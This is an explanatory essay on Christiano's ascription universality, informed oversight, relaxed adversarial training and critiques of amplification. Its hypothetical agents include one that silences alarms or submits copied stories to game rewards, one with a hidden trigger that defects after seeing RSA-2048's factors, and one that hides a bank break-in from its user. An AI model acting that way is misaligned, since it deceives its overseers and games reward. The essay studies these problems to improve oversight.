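The definition requires more than Christiano wanted, because A would have to know every fact that the engineer knows. Suppose she thinks of a number and tells nobody, and let X be the statement that the number is even. She knows whether X is true, but A can only give X a probability of 0.5. The equation fails, although her secret has nothing to do with whether A understands C.

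A reader suggested a repair in the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Under this condition, the engineer may disagree with A, but once she knows A's estimate of X, nothing more she learns about A or C should change her own estimate. The secret number is no longer a problem, because she is certain about it before and after.

Christiano replied with a counterexample. Let Y be either 0 or 1, a fact that the engineer knows and A doesn't. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two quantities that A and C know and the engineer doesn't, and let X = Z[Y]. For example, suppose there are two locked boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each either empty or holding a coin. A and C have looked inside both. The engineer hasn't, but she has secretly chosen box 1, and X is the statement that her box holds a coin.

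Suppose that only box 1 holds a coin and that C chose box 1. A doesn't know which box C chose, so A's estimate that the chosen box holds a coin is 0.5. When C hears this estimate, she can work out that exactly one box holds a coin, but not which, so her estimate is also 0.5. If she also hears that A is sure there is a coin in box 1, her estimate rises to 1. The repaired condition fails, even though A knows everything about the boxes that C knows.

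Because the definition depends on a viewpoint, an overseer can be universal for one person and not for another. A debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Paul's viewpoint unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Christiano accepts this as normal for products. If Google's engineers conclude that their AI serves its users well, a user with different beliefs may disagree, as he might about anything else Google makes.

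The problem is worse for the impoverished overseer, whose members see so little at a time that they can't use much of what they know. From an ordinary person's viewpoint, such an overseer plainly isn't universal. One could judge it from an equally impoverished viewpoint, but a reader objected that people have no obvious reason to accept that verdict. Christiano asked the reader to imagine a proof that someone who knew little chemistry would expect a certain AI to behave well. He thought people should be pretty happy with such a proof, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist could have foreseen. He also said a good definition would never lead to such a roundabout conclusion, and he hoped a better account of justified belief would remove the need for a viewpoint. Philosophers have long worked on justified belief without finding the account he needs.

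Even in the best case, the engineer learns only that she should expect A to cope with C. If C proposes a computer design with a working hidden backdoor, she expects A to know about it. C might still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Someone who searches through enough programs may find one that gets lucky in this way. Christiano responds by counting the whole search as part of C.

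### Dominance and deference to experts

Philosophers who study when people should defer to an expert have examined conditions much like this one. The best known is Reflection, the principle that someone who learns an expert's opinions should adopt them. Christiano's condition includes something very close to Reflection, since Φ may describe A's estimates and leave out C's. It also requires that hearing C's estimates makes no further difference. In the example with two signals, the overseer that ignores C meets the first requirement for X but not the second.

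In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues argue that Reflection is too strong because it breaks down for "modest" experts, who are less than certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. Someone who supposes that the expert holds a particular set of opinions is certain, under that supposition, that the expert holds them. A modest expert isn't certain of this, so the person deferring can't adopt all of the expert's opinions.

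Dominance runs into the same difficulty if X can be a statement about A's own answers. Suppose A would answer 0.6 to some hard question. Without working through it, A gives only a 70% chance that its answer would fall between 0.55 and 0.65. An engineer who learns that A's answer is about 0.6 is certain of something A considers 70% likely, so the equation fails. An overseer made of millions of small steps could easily be in this position, because predicting its own answer might take as much work as producing it.

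One popular fix, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning their own opinions. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak by imagining an expert who always gives a probability of 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. Anyone who learned these opinions, including the expert, could work out the truth by reversing them. New Reflection therefore permits deference to someone who is reliably wrong.

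Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to an expert is to prefer making any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They prove, for a finite number of possibilities, that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which says that for any quantity X and any threshold t, if a person learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, then her own estimate should be at least t. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on a wide enough range of accuracy measures. A person can defer to a modest expert in this sense. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the expert gives 90% to the first when it is true and 80% to the second when it is true. A person with no idea which is true does better to let the expert decide.

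Total Trust could not simply replace Christiano's equation, because Total Trust allows people to improve on the expert. *Local trust*, a LessWrong post that draws on the same research, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. If you learn that she is at least 75% confident of rain, your estimate rises from 40% to 75%. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, it rises only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather bet with her estimates than with your original 40%, but you can do better by combining her forecast with what you know.

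In oversight, C may allow the engineer to improve on A. For the statement X in the example with two signals, the overseer that ignores C passes Total Trust easily, since the engineer starts at 0.5 and would much rather use A's reports. If Total Trust also had to hold after she learned C's report, this overseer would fail, because A's estimate would be 0.9 and hers only 0.69. This condition would be weaker than Christiano's equation, and an overseer that can't perfectly predict its own answers might be able to satisfy it.

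The post on Alice also stresses that real expertise is limited in scope. People trust a forecaster about rain but not about share prices. Christiano's definition covers every bounded quantity, which is why a number in the engineer's head can keep it from being met. A narrower definition could cover only the matters that C's work bears on, but somebody would have to specify those matters, and the example of the boxes shows how easily they mix with facts that only the engineer knows.

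### What counts as a belief

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger asks which computation people should be interpreting. He imagines an AI that plans to deceive its programmers, and then a lookup table that lists everything this AI would have said. The table gives the same deceptive answers but does no planning, so anyone who inspects it will find no hidden beliefs. Real AI systems won't be giant tables, but Hubinger worries that the harmful thinking could happen during training, particularly during distillation, and leave only its results in the finished model.

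Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate and said people should be interested in the process that produced it. This answers the objection in principle, because C can be any computation, including one that covers the training. But Hubinger points out that, in practice, making every part of a finished model transparent may not be enough if its training process stays opaque.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher who commented on Christiano's post, doubts that people can infer beliefs from behaviour at all. He had argued earlier that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its preferences, even if one favours simple explanations, and he sees the same problem with beliefs. A losing chess program may be trying to win but misjudging the position, or judging it correctly and trying to lose. Somebody has to decide which mistakes to attribute to the program, so Armstrong says people are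 "prescribing" beliefs instead of discovering them.

Christiano told another reader that he doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter about what a program believes, because the overseer has to compete with every reasonable interpretation. That answers part of Armstrong's objection, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", which Christiano never defines. He gives examples and a rule of thumb that the method of interpretation mustn't do the "hard work" itself.

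Silly interpretations do no harm. One could say that a program that adds numbers has beliefs about which sums please God, but the engineer gives those beliefs no weight, so A easily dominates them. Interpretations that are too clever are a problem. If a method of interpretation solved hard problems itself and attributed the answers to a pocket calculator, A would have to be as intelligent as the method to dominate the calculator.

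The room with Alice and Bob falls somewhere between these cases. Turning a list of atoms into facts about two people takes a lot of work. If a reasonable interpretation can't involve that much work, the program has no ascribed beliefs about Alice or Bob, so an overseer that merely emulates it can't be faulted for lacking them. Christiano acknowledges the difficulty. To make his case against emulation in this example, he assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable method does ascribe these beliefs.

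Maggie Hayes tried to rewrite the definition without the word "belief". The new version refers to facts that people can state and that shape what a program does. It needs a causal condition to exclude irrelevant facts, but Hayes doesn't supply one. Anyone who did would also have to explain how the fact that 113327 is prime can cause anything, when the number couldn't have been composite.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty in terms of an agent's beliefs, which it represents as a causal model made up of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and probabilities. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent's model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. An agent that sees only reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed can therefore give an honest answer about sunshine that turns out to be wrong.

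Friedl and colleagues get this precision by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the world and that the agent and its developers share a language for them, so "sunshine" means the same thing to everyone. The assumption fails for a simulation made only of atoms, which has no variable for whether Bob is about to leave. Friedl and colleagues recognise this limit and ask what an honest answer would be when a question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

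## The hopeful view: an overseer that can learn what the program learned

Christiano argues that, if what counts as a belief can be settled, an overseer that dominates the program it oversees would solve the problem of informed oversight. He also argues, much more tentatively, that such an overseer could exist. Programs that learn from data get their knowledge from that data, so an overseer with the same data may be able to learn the same things.

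### Why a dominant overseer gives the right rewards

Suppose an agent, C, defends a company's computer network. The company can't observe security directly, so it rewards C whenever nobody appears to have broken in. C can earn this reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms that would reveal them. An overseer can't tell which C is doing just by recording everything it does, because she learns almost nothing from a stream of bits crossing an interface unless she knows what the bits are for.

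Now let the overseer, A, set the reward. Write U(a) for how good an action a really is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument has four premises:

1. A can answer the question "How good is action a?" in its language.
2. The reward for each action is A's estimate of its value, r(a) = E₁[U(a)].
3. C takes whichever available action has the highest reward.
4. From the engineer's viewpoint, A's beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that one can reasonably ascribe to C.

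Suppose C can either patch a server (a₁) or silence an alarm (a₂), and it patches the server. By premise 3, a₁ has the higher reward, say 0.8 against 0.3. By premise 2, these numbers are A's estimates of U(a₁) and U(a₂). By premise 4, the engineer adopts both numbers, whatever else she learns about the beliefs of A and C. If Φ stands for everything she has learned about those beliefs, then

E[U(a₁) | Φ] − E[U(a₂) | Φ] ≈ 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

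So she must expect the action C took to be better than the one it rejected. The same reasoning works for any other pair of actions, and she can follow it without knowing anything about servers or alarms.

An overseer that is accurate on average wouldn't be enough. Suppose the story-writing agent has 100 stories to choose from. A knows that ten are copies, worth 0, and 90 are original, worth 1, but can't tell which are which. So A scores every story at 0.9, which is exactly right on average. C knows which ten it copied. If copying takes slightly less effort and every story earns the same reward, C may well submit a copy each time, and the engineer who expected 0.9 gets 0. Dominance excludes this case, because the engineer would stop believing A's 0.9 as soon as she learned that C took the story from a book.

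jessicat's condition concerns what the agent can tell about its own reward. Christiano instead draws a conclusion about what the engineer should expect, which she needs to know when deciding whether to use the agent.

Her expectation could still be wrong. Christiano thinks it should be good enough, because people worry about AI when they have some argument that things will go badly, and a technique that defeats the argument addresses the worry, even if something else goes wrong. A also has to know about any blind spot of its own that C would exploit, such as a habit of overlooking one kind of side effect.

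Judging actions also takes computation. If scoring an action takes ten times as much computation as choosing one, the overseer can realistically score fewer than one action in ten. Christiano thinks that even a tenfold slowdown might be a minor drawback compared with giving up training by reward altogether.

### Giving the overseer the same data

Premise 4 is the hard one. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers over an enormous number of examples to improve its score, and the network may pick up many regularities along the way. An overseer who judges each action without having seen those examples is at a disadvantage. One of Christiano's readers suggested letting her look at the training data as well. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to think informed oversight might be possible, but nothing guarantees that she would learn as much from the data as the network did.

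*Towards formalizing universality* tests the idea on four hypothetical programs. Three of them search through possible programs until they find one, f, that correctly answers a large set of historical questions, and then use f to answer new questions. The overseer is HCH, and the people in the tree can consult the historical questions and answers.

In the easiest case, f reasons by deduction, drawing conclusions from the facts in the question and a few axioms. For example, it might answer questions about a poker game using the rules of poker and an axiom such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Everything f concludes along the way counts as one of its beliefs.

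People can follow these deductions, so they can judge how well the axioms explain the historical answers. Suppose they start by giving the twitching axiom a 1% chance of being true. They then check 40 hands in which somebody later found out whether Bob had lied, and find that the twitch pointed to the right answer in 32. If twitching is a sign that is right 80% of the time, this record is about 2,200 times as probable as it would be if twitching meant nothing. Updating on this record with Bayes' theorem moves the odds from 99 to 1 against the axiom to about 22 to 1 in favour, a probability of 96%. The overseer can now apply the axiom to a new hand and reach the same conclusions as f. Nobody has to see all 40 hands, since each helper can check one and others can add up the results.

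But 1% would be too high a starting figure for a strange axiom found by a large search. If the search tried a million useless axioms on those 40 hands, about 90 would do this well by luck. The overseer should start far below 1%, and would need more hands before believing the axiom.

In the second case, f contains a model of physics. It sets up the situation in the question, runs the model forward and reads the answer off the final state. The overseer can run the model too, see that it accounts for the historical answers and conclude that it is accurate. She can then calculate the final state for a new situation. But if f simulates the room with Alice and Bob, the final state is a list of atoms, and she still needs to work out from it whether Bob is about to leave.

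### How a translation earns belief

To get from the atoms to Bob, the overseer needs a bridging hypothesis, which she can test against things she already knows.

Suppose somebody finds a calculation on the positions of the atoms that always gives 0 or 1, and proposes that 1 means the room's door is open. The overseer knows from other evidence whether the door was open at 20 different moments, and the output is correct every time. If the output were unrelated to the door, it would have an even chance of being correct at each moment, so the probability of 20 matches would be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

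The overseer also has to penalize the translation for its complexity. A common rule halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit (yes-or-no choice) needed to state it. If specifying the calculation and its meaning takes 10 bits, the translation starts at 2⁻¹⁰. It predicts all 20 matches with certainty, while coincidence would produce them with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the odds favor the translation by 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

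| Length of translation | Matches it explains | Odds for the translation against coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 20 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 30 bits | 20 | 1 to 1,024 |

Once the overseer believes the translation, she can use it when she has no other evidence about the door. It can also help her judge other translations. People don't walk through closed doors, so if somebody proposes that a certain clump of atoms is Bob, and the clump passes through the doorway only when the number is 1, both translations become more credible.

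Christiano hopes that finding a translation won't be much harder than finding the program was. The search picked f because it answered questions about people and doors, so f must already contain part of the translation. The hope is reasonable for the kinds of question in the data, but if nobody asked whether Bob was upset, f may have no routine for working that out from the atoms, even though the atoms determine it.

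### A method that no person would use

The third program is meant to be alien. It is always asked whether the stock market will go up today, and it answers by building a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each row and the column with the same number stand for the same statement about the world. Row 0 stands for "the market goes up", but the program doesn't label the other rows. The entry M(i, j) plays the role of the probability that statements i and j are both true, so a diagonal entry, such as M(0, 0), is the probability of a single statement.

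The program requires the entries to behave as probabilities would. If the context shows that i is true, then "i and j" has the same probability as j, so M(i, j) = M(j, j). If i and j together imply k, then M(i, j) can't be larger than M(i, k). The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual joint probabilities is, because the average of a squared number can't be negative. Many matrices meet these conditions, so the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and outputs M(0, 0).

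A tiny version shows how this can give sensible answers. Take three statements: one already known to be true, "the market goes up", and "the central bank cuts interest rates". Suppose that a cut guarantees a rise, and that the program has nothing else to go on. With u for the probability of a rise and c for the probability of a cut, the matrix is

| | Known truth | Market up | Rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
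| Known truth | 1 | u | c |
| Market up | u | u | c |
| Rate cut | c | c | c |

Its determinant is c(u − c)(1 − u). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3, which gives c = 1/3 and u = 2/3. The program therefore assigns equal probability to the three possible cases (a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither) and reports a 2/3 chance that the market will go up. It also computes a 1/3 chance of a rate cut, which it never reports. A full-sized version might have thousands of unlabeled rows like the one for the rate cut.

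There is a mathematical argument for why this method tends to produce accurate beliefs, but Christiano doesn't want the overseer to rely on it. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding f, and may be much harder. Even if somebody found it, a version that people could follow might be far longer than f. He also doesn't expect every good method to have a clean argument behind it, so an overseer who needed one would fail on the methods that don't.

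Instead, she has to learn from the record. She can easily learn that f predicts the market well, but learning what the other rows mean and whether to believe them is hard. For that she needs a bridging hypothesis that labels the rows. In the small example, labelling the third row "rate cut" explains why the program sets two of its entries equal, because a cut guarantees a rise.

She can then explain the program's success in two ways. She might say that taking constraints from these labels and picking the matrix with the largest determinant happens to give good predictions. Or she might say that, under these labels, matrices with larger determinants tend to describe the world. With the second claim, she needs only one translation to explain both the constraints and the good predictions. Christiano hopes this explanation will be the simpler one exactly when people would, on reflection, believe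 that the matrix captures reality.

He calls this discussion pretty speculative, and he has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning for it. A more basic problem is that the argument includes no reason why the simplest explanation should be the one people would accept after reflection. If the two differ, the overseer will be confident in a simple but wrong set of labels.

### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

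The fourth program has no track record to learn from. It contains a process f that designs a new way of reasoning, g, and starts to use it with little or no testing. Similarly, a programmer might build an automated mathematician that accepts only proofs that pass a checker. She will trust its theorems from the start because she knows how it works.

Here Christiano takes a more direct route. Outsiders trust g because they trust f and f expects g to work. If the overseer already dominates f, she knows any good reasons f has for expecting this. She can then start work on g knowing everything f knew as well as everything she knew before. If g designs a third method, she can repeat the process.

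Christiano is tentatively optimistic about agents that design other agents, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work". But the two cases can overlap, for example if f came out of a blind search and picks designs by something like instinct. Then f has no stated reasons for the overseer to learn, and she must again infer from its record what its instincts are sensitive to.

### Where translation fails

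The overseer can share the beliefs of the physics model or the matrix program only if she finds a good translation, and the search for one can fail in two ways.

There may be no short translation. A program could divide up the world so differently from people that its internal quantities match human concepts only with a long list of exceptions. If the translation needs 30 bits to account for 20 matches, the overseer should treat the matches as a coincidence. She would be right to reject the translation on that evidence, even though the program might still be using the quantity to make excellent predictions.

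Or a short translation may exist but be too hard to find. There are only about a thousand possible translations of 10 bits, so a team could try them all. A translation of 60 bits that explained 100 matches would beat coincidence by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion to one, but there are more than 10¹⁸ candidates. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need over 36,000 years. Training avoids trying every possible neural network by building on small, measurable improvements to a poor one. An overseer may have no such improvements to build on, because a translation that is half right may explain no more than one that is completely wrong.

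In the idealised version of universality, perfect optimisation would find the 60-bit translation at once, so only the first failure could occur. A practical overseer has to deal with both failures. However, she can examine the program itself, and tools that show what each part of a network responds to might greatly reduce the search. Experiments are needed to find out by how much.

### Trusting a method because it works

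Not every black box contains something the overseer needs to know. Linear regression, for example, can estimate house prices from floor area and distance to the station by finding the weights that best fit past sales. Running it is much easier than choosing good weights by hand, but Christiano thinks it probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't. He was once asked whether an overseer has to reverse-engineer a model or only make sure that it isn't doing something malign. He answered that the requirement is in between, and that she has to know the facts the model knows, including those that have nothing to do with malice.

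He allows an overseer to use an intuition simply because it works. The extra obligation begins when the intuition also reflects facts that the historical record can't test. His example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for stating theorems without proving them. Suppose that other mathematicians prove many of Ramanujan's theorems and come to trust his intuitions. Those intuitions also suggest many other claims that nobody can verify, and the question is whether the mathematicians should believe those too.

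Christiano answers that they can, as long as "Ramanujan's intuitions are true" was more probable at the outset than "Ramanujan's intuitions are true just in the cases I can check". The initial probabilities matter because both hypotheses predict the same result for every check, so even a thousand successful checks would not change the odds between them.

Wei Dai objected that the second hypothesis might end up with a probability of almost 50%, which doesn't seem safe, especially if amplification relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. By the rule used for the door, the two hypotheses would be equally probable only if they were equally simple, and the second has an extra clause. If the clause adds 10 bits, the second hypothesis has a probability of about one in a thousand. If it adds one bit, the probability is one in three. Dai's point about repetition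 holds even when the probability of error is much smaller than 50%. A system that relies on 100 separate judgements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong.

Christiano also doubted that a method that was right only where people could check it would usually cause a catastrophe, since a wrong theorem is only an error. The serious danger is a method with aims of its own, which gives true answers to earn trust that it means to exploit later. Being right only where people can check would then follow naturally from those aims rather than being an odd extra condition. The method's record can't reveal this, so the overseer has to find it inside the method, and Christiano described this as one of the most important places to tighten up the definition.

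A good record can mislead people even when nothing has aims of its own, because success is judged only by whatever measurement was used. Suppose a man with an imperfect detector tries many ways of protecting his network, and one of them happens to stop the detector from registering attacks. His records make this look like the best defence he has tried, so he uses it more.

In mathematics, by contrast, a complete check can let people trust a result without understanding its proof. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-written proofs of a conjecture from 1979 (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The conjecture is, roughly, that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix, which differs from the determinant only in its signs. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which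 a computer can check a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include every step, however trivial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doesn't fully understand another recent Lean-checked proof but considers it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. People still have to understand the theorem's statement, because Lean can't check that it means what they think it means, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reports, the formal statement was a single line, the only mathematics that people wrote for the project. Nobody can write such a line for "this change keeps the company's network safe", so an overseer of the network agent can't leave the job to a checker.

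### What the agent will do later

Even a perfect overseer of this kind knows only what the agent knows now. Premise 3 of the argument about rewards is that the agent takes the action with the highest reward, but training can make this true only in situations like those the agent trained on. After training, the agent may meet new situations where nobody scores its actions.

Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. RSA encryption is secure only if such numbers are hard to factor, and nobody had publicly shown a practical attack on it by 28 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). The agent in the example behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and badly from then on. It earns full marks throughout training. It doesn't know the factors, or whether it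 will ever see them, so it is hard to say that it "knows" it will betray anyone. The overseer can share all of the agent's beliefs about what it does in training and still be right to reward every action.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which an adversary system looks for inputs that make the agent misbehave and developers train the agent to behave well on them. It fails here because the adversary might understand the agent perfectly and still be unable to produce the input that triggers the misbehavior, since it would first have to factor RSA-2048.

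Christiano proposes to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it, for example "the agent sees the correct factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input and gives his two conditions for the method. It must be easy enough for an agent to always behave acceptably on pseudo-inputs, and easy for the adversary to find one that exposes a bad agent. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "the agent kills everyone", which no agent could pass. The two conditions are in tension because giving the adversary more freedom to describe situations also makes it easier to condemn a harmless agent.

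The adversary would need to see inside the agent to know which situations to describe, so this proposal needs much the same understanding as universality does. It also has gaps of its own, because an agent could contain its trigger in a scrambled form, and working out whether two differently built circuits do the same thing generally takes a great deal of computation. The trigger could also be a condition that nobody knows how to meet, such as a file whose digital fingerprint under a standard formula is all zeros. Mathematicians expect that such a file exists, but no one has proved it, so the adversary can't show that the situation it describes is possible.

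One could instead let the adversary make small changes inside the agent, on the theory that a secretly hostile agent is only a small change away from an openly hostile one. Deleting the condition "if RSA-2048 has been factored" would be enough to expose this agent. But a small change could also turn a harmless agent's ability to predict a hostile opponent into hostile behaviour, so the test might wrongly reject that agent.

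### The process that made the agent

The overseer also has to dominate the whole training process as well as the finished agent, because of cases like Evan Hubinger's lookup table. *Nuances with ascription universality* treats universality as a kind of honesty, in which a system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs one could ascribe to it. Christiano thought this was probably a better approach than his own in the long run, though harder to use in the arguments he was making at the time.

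Training can even produce an attack on the overseer that nobody planned. Suppose A has an unnoticed flaw that makes it give very high marks to any report that mentions a certain theorem. Training makes many small changes to the agent, and one of them happens to make it think about the theorem. The reports score well, so training strengthens the habit. The agent doesn't know about the flaw, so an overseer who learns everything the agent knows still won't learn why the scores went up. Only someone who looks at the whole training run could notice that the marks rose when the theorem appeared, although the work got no better.

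Developers could save copies of the agent throughout training and let the overseer inspect them for developing attacks. If oversight works up to some point and fails from there on, she can find that point by testing the middle copy, discarding the half that can't contain it and repeating, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 copies. The developers can then retrain from the last good copy. This relies on training being gradual, so that an attack takes many steps to develop and an earlier version of the system, suitably amplified, can always recognise what the next one is becoming. Present methods mostly change a network in small steps. If a future method could skip a long series of small changes by predicting where they lead, the overseer would have no intermediate copies to inspect.

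## The view that small steps turn the person into a circuit element

The hopeful argument assumes that the people in the tree can use what they know. Wei Dai, who supplied the example of the bilingual translator, doubts that meta-execution lets them. Someone who sees two or three words at a time can still follow rules, but so can a computer. If people in the tree only follow rules, it is hard to see how their expertise or good sense would affect the result.

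### The translator who may not read the sentence

Dai gave Christiano a challenge about a hypothetical person, Hugh, who translates between two languages better than the best machine translator, a neural network trained on pairs of sentences. The challenge was to build a system out of copies of Hugh who see only small messages, and have it translate at least as well as the network.

Dai could think of only one way, which is for each copy to do the arithmetic of one artificial neuron. The copy multiplies a few numbers by stored weights, adds them up and passes on the total. Together the copies translate exactly as well as the network, which is a worse translator than Hugh. Each copy is then a "human transistor", in Dai's phrase, and uses none of Hugh's knowledge of the two languages, not even what the words mean.

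Christiano replied that the copies could instead turn the source text into a description of its meaning, and then turn that description into the other language. Written instructions would tell each copy how to record meanings, with pointers standing for the parts. A copy asked about the phrase "something you design for the present" might reply that it refers to a thing the listener regularly designs for use at the time of designing it, with a pointer standing for each piece of this reply. He would also list other meanings, since "present" can also mean a gift.

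To test this, Dai chose a 20-word sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still" and goes on to say for how long. Christiano's procedure splits the sentence in two in every possible way. Copies list plausible meanings for each half, and other copies judge what each pair of meanings could mean together and how plausible the combination is. Each half is then split the same way until only single words remain.

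A 20-word sentence can be cut in 19 places. If every copy starts with no saved answers, each extra word triples the number of phrases to interpret, so a 20-word sentence needs 3¹⁹ interpretations, or about 1.2 billion. Saving and reusing answers reduces this to 210, the number of different phrases in the sentence. Neither figure includes the work of comparing meanings.

Christiano thought that the procedure would find one meaning fairly directly. Dai had also been considering another, that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano said the system would have to go much deeper to find that one, perhaps by searching a very large collection of text for similar uses. A fluent reader who saw the whole sentence might notice both meanings.

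Dai also argued that translating by way of meanings would require Christiano's copies to do linguistics. Models at the time could learn to translate from examples, but they could not learn linguistics. Christiano accepted that, in general, amplification works only if a model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the final task. Models have improved greatly since then, but this restriction applies at any level of ability, because the steps may always be harder to learn than the task.

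Dai's other example was predicting a property of a molecule. A network might learn to do this from measurements alone. Copies of Hugh would have to simulate the molecule in small steps, after first discovering quantum mechanics if they didn't already know it. Christiano answered that the copies should use whatever structure lets the network make its predictions. Sometimes this would be an opaque rule that just happens to work, in which case someone would need a separate argument that it was safe to rely on.

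### Finding the mistake

Dai asked how a tree of people would learn from its mistakes, such as a translation that a customer sends back. When a neural network makes an error, training traces the error back through the network and adjusts all the weights that contributed to it, but Hugh has no weights to adjust.

Suppose the system has to choose between two meanings of a sentence. One huge subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is, another does the same for the second, and the system picks the wrong one. A programmer with hand-written translation software could check each part's output, use her feel for the language to notice which result sounded wrong, and trace it to the fault. The copies of Hugh have that feel too, but none of them sees enough of the text to use it.

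William Saunders, another participant in the discussion, suggested starting at the top, where the customer has supplied the right answer. For each subquestion, the system would look for a different reply that could have improved the result, then repeat this one level down. This would take about as much work as producing the translation did. Suppose an amplified overseer breaks a vase because its store of background facts doesn't mention that vases are breakable. The search would find the place where somebody looked up the vase and found nothing, and the system would add the missing fact.

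The vase is an easy case because only one thing was missing. Dai pointed out that the replies might all be correct but combined wrongly, or that any of several changes might fix the result. If two estimates add up to 8 and the total should have been 10, either one could be too low. Saunders thought the system could adjust everything a little and let later corrections resolve the ambiguity, as happens when neural networks are trained.

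Christiano expected to add the mistake to a store of past experience and trust the process that makes decisions from it, rather than use a mechanism like this. The aim was to make fewer mistakes than an agent trained by reward, not to correct them the way that agent does.

But the copies may all lack a concept they need. Dai's example was implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. Someone who says some of the children fidgeted usually suggests that not all did. If no copy knows about implicature, a store of bad translations will help only if the system can discover the idea itself, which begins to look like scientific research. Christiano answered that a trained agent copes without doing research, so the tree should use whatever mechanism the agent uses.

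However, the agent finds its mechanism by trial and error. Christiano had already called searching for trees that perform well "scary business", because it brings back the ordinary dangers of machine learning. When Dai pressed him on this, he said that some trial and error was unavoidable and that people should be careful with it. He gave the example of a random circuit of 20 logic gates hidden in a box, where at some point one can only guess and check.

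This may keep the system competitive, but much of Dai's objection still applies. The system still lacks the translation skill that Hugh can't put into words, and replaces it with a search for whatever performs well.

### Whether good sense also needs the whole task

Dai cared more about "corrigibility" than about French. Corrigibility means roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Christiano's approach depends on people having this attitude and on amplification preserving it. In Dai's view, acting on it takes skill, because an assistant must understand the user, interpret the request in light of that understanding, and weigh it against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. Much of this relies on knowledge of people that nobody can put into words. If Hugh can use that knowledge only when he sees a whole request, then a copy of him who sees "the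 [x] that satisfies [y]" can't use it. Dai therefore expected the overseer to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities.

Christiano said that he meant something narrower. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into his bank, not knowing that he would object. Christiano counted this as incompetence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Incorrigible behaviour in this sense requires active steps, such as concealing evidence or weakening people's means of correcting the AI, so Christiano thought it more plausible that people could reliably avoid such behaviour. Dai later noted that the original argument had used the word differently.

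The narrower standard is easier for a person with a small view to meet. But under it the person mainly contributes restraint, and the system has to get its understanding of users from elsewhere. Dai thought learning it from people outside the system would only move the problem. The system may corrupt those people if it shows them long messages, and then learn from their corrupted judgement, but it won't get all the knowledge it needs if it shows them short ones.

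Dai also asked why the system needed people at all. If Hugh follows instructions on small inputs, programmers could presumably write the instructions as code. Saunders replied that asking a person what a word might mean is easier than writing a dictionary, and Dai answered that dictionaries already exist. Christiano said that amplification and distillation could turn a correct but hopelessly slow method into a fast one, and that even a person who sees very little can express more than hand-written code can. He considered the first reason more important, but it doesn't depend on having a person in the system.

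Christiano had gone further in *Universality and security amplification*. He wrote that if the impoverished overseer can support arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, one could record people's answers to all the simple questions in a giant table and consult it over and over. Nobody would then take part in the computation. He gave about a 50% chance that a successful version of amplification would rest on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and 50% that it would rest on a messier core learned from humans. So he could accept the comparison with a circuit element. He and Dai disagree about whether the table would contain enough to support such reasoning.

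### Good people in a bad system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a more general objection in March 2018. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he argues that the whole tree need not have good values even if every person in it does. Searle's room may understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't, but then the man has no influence over the room's replies. If the room orders food in Chinese, he can't make the order reflect his tastes.

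Christiano described to Yudkowsky people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and not unfair.

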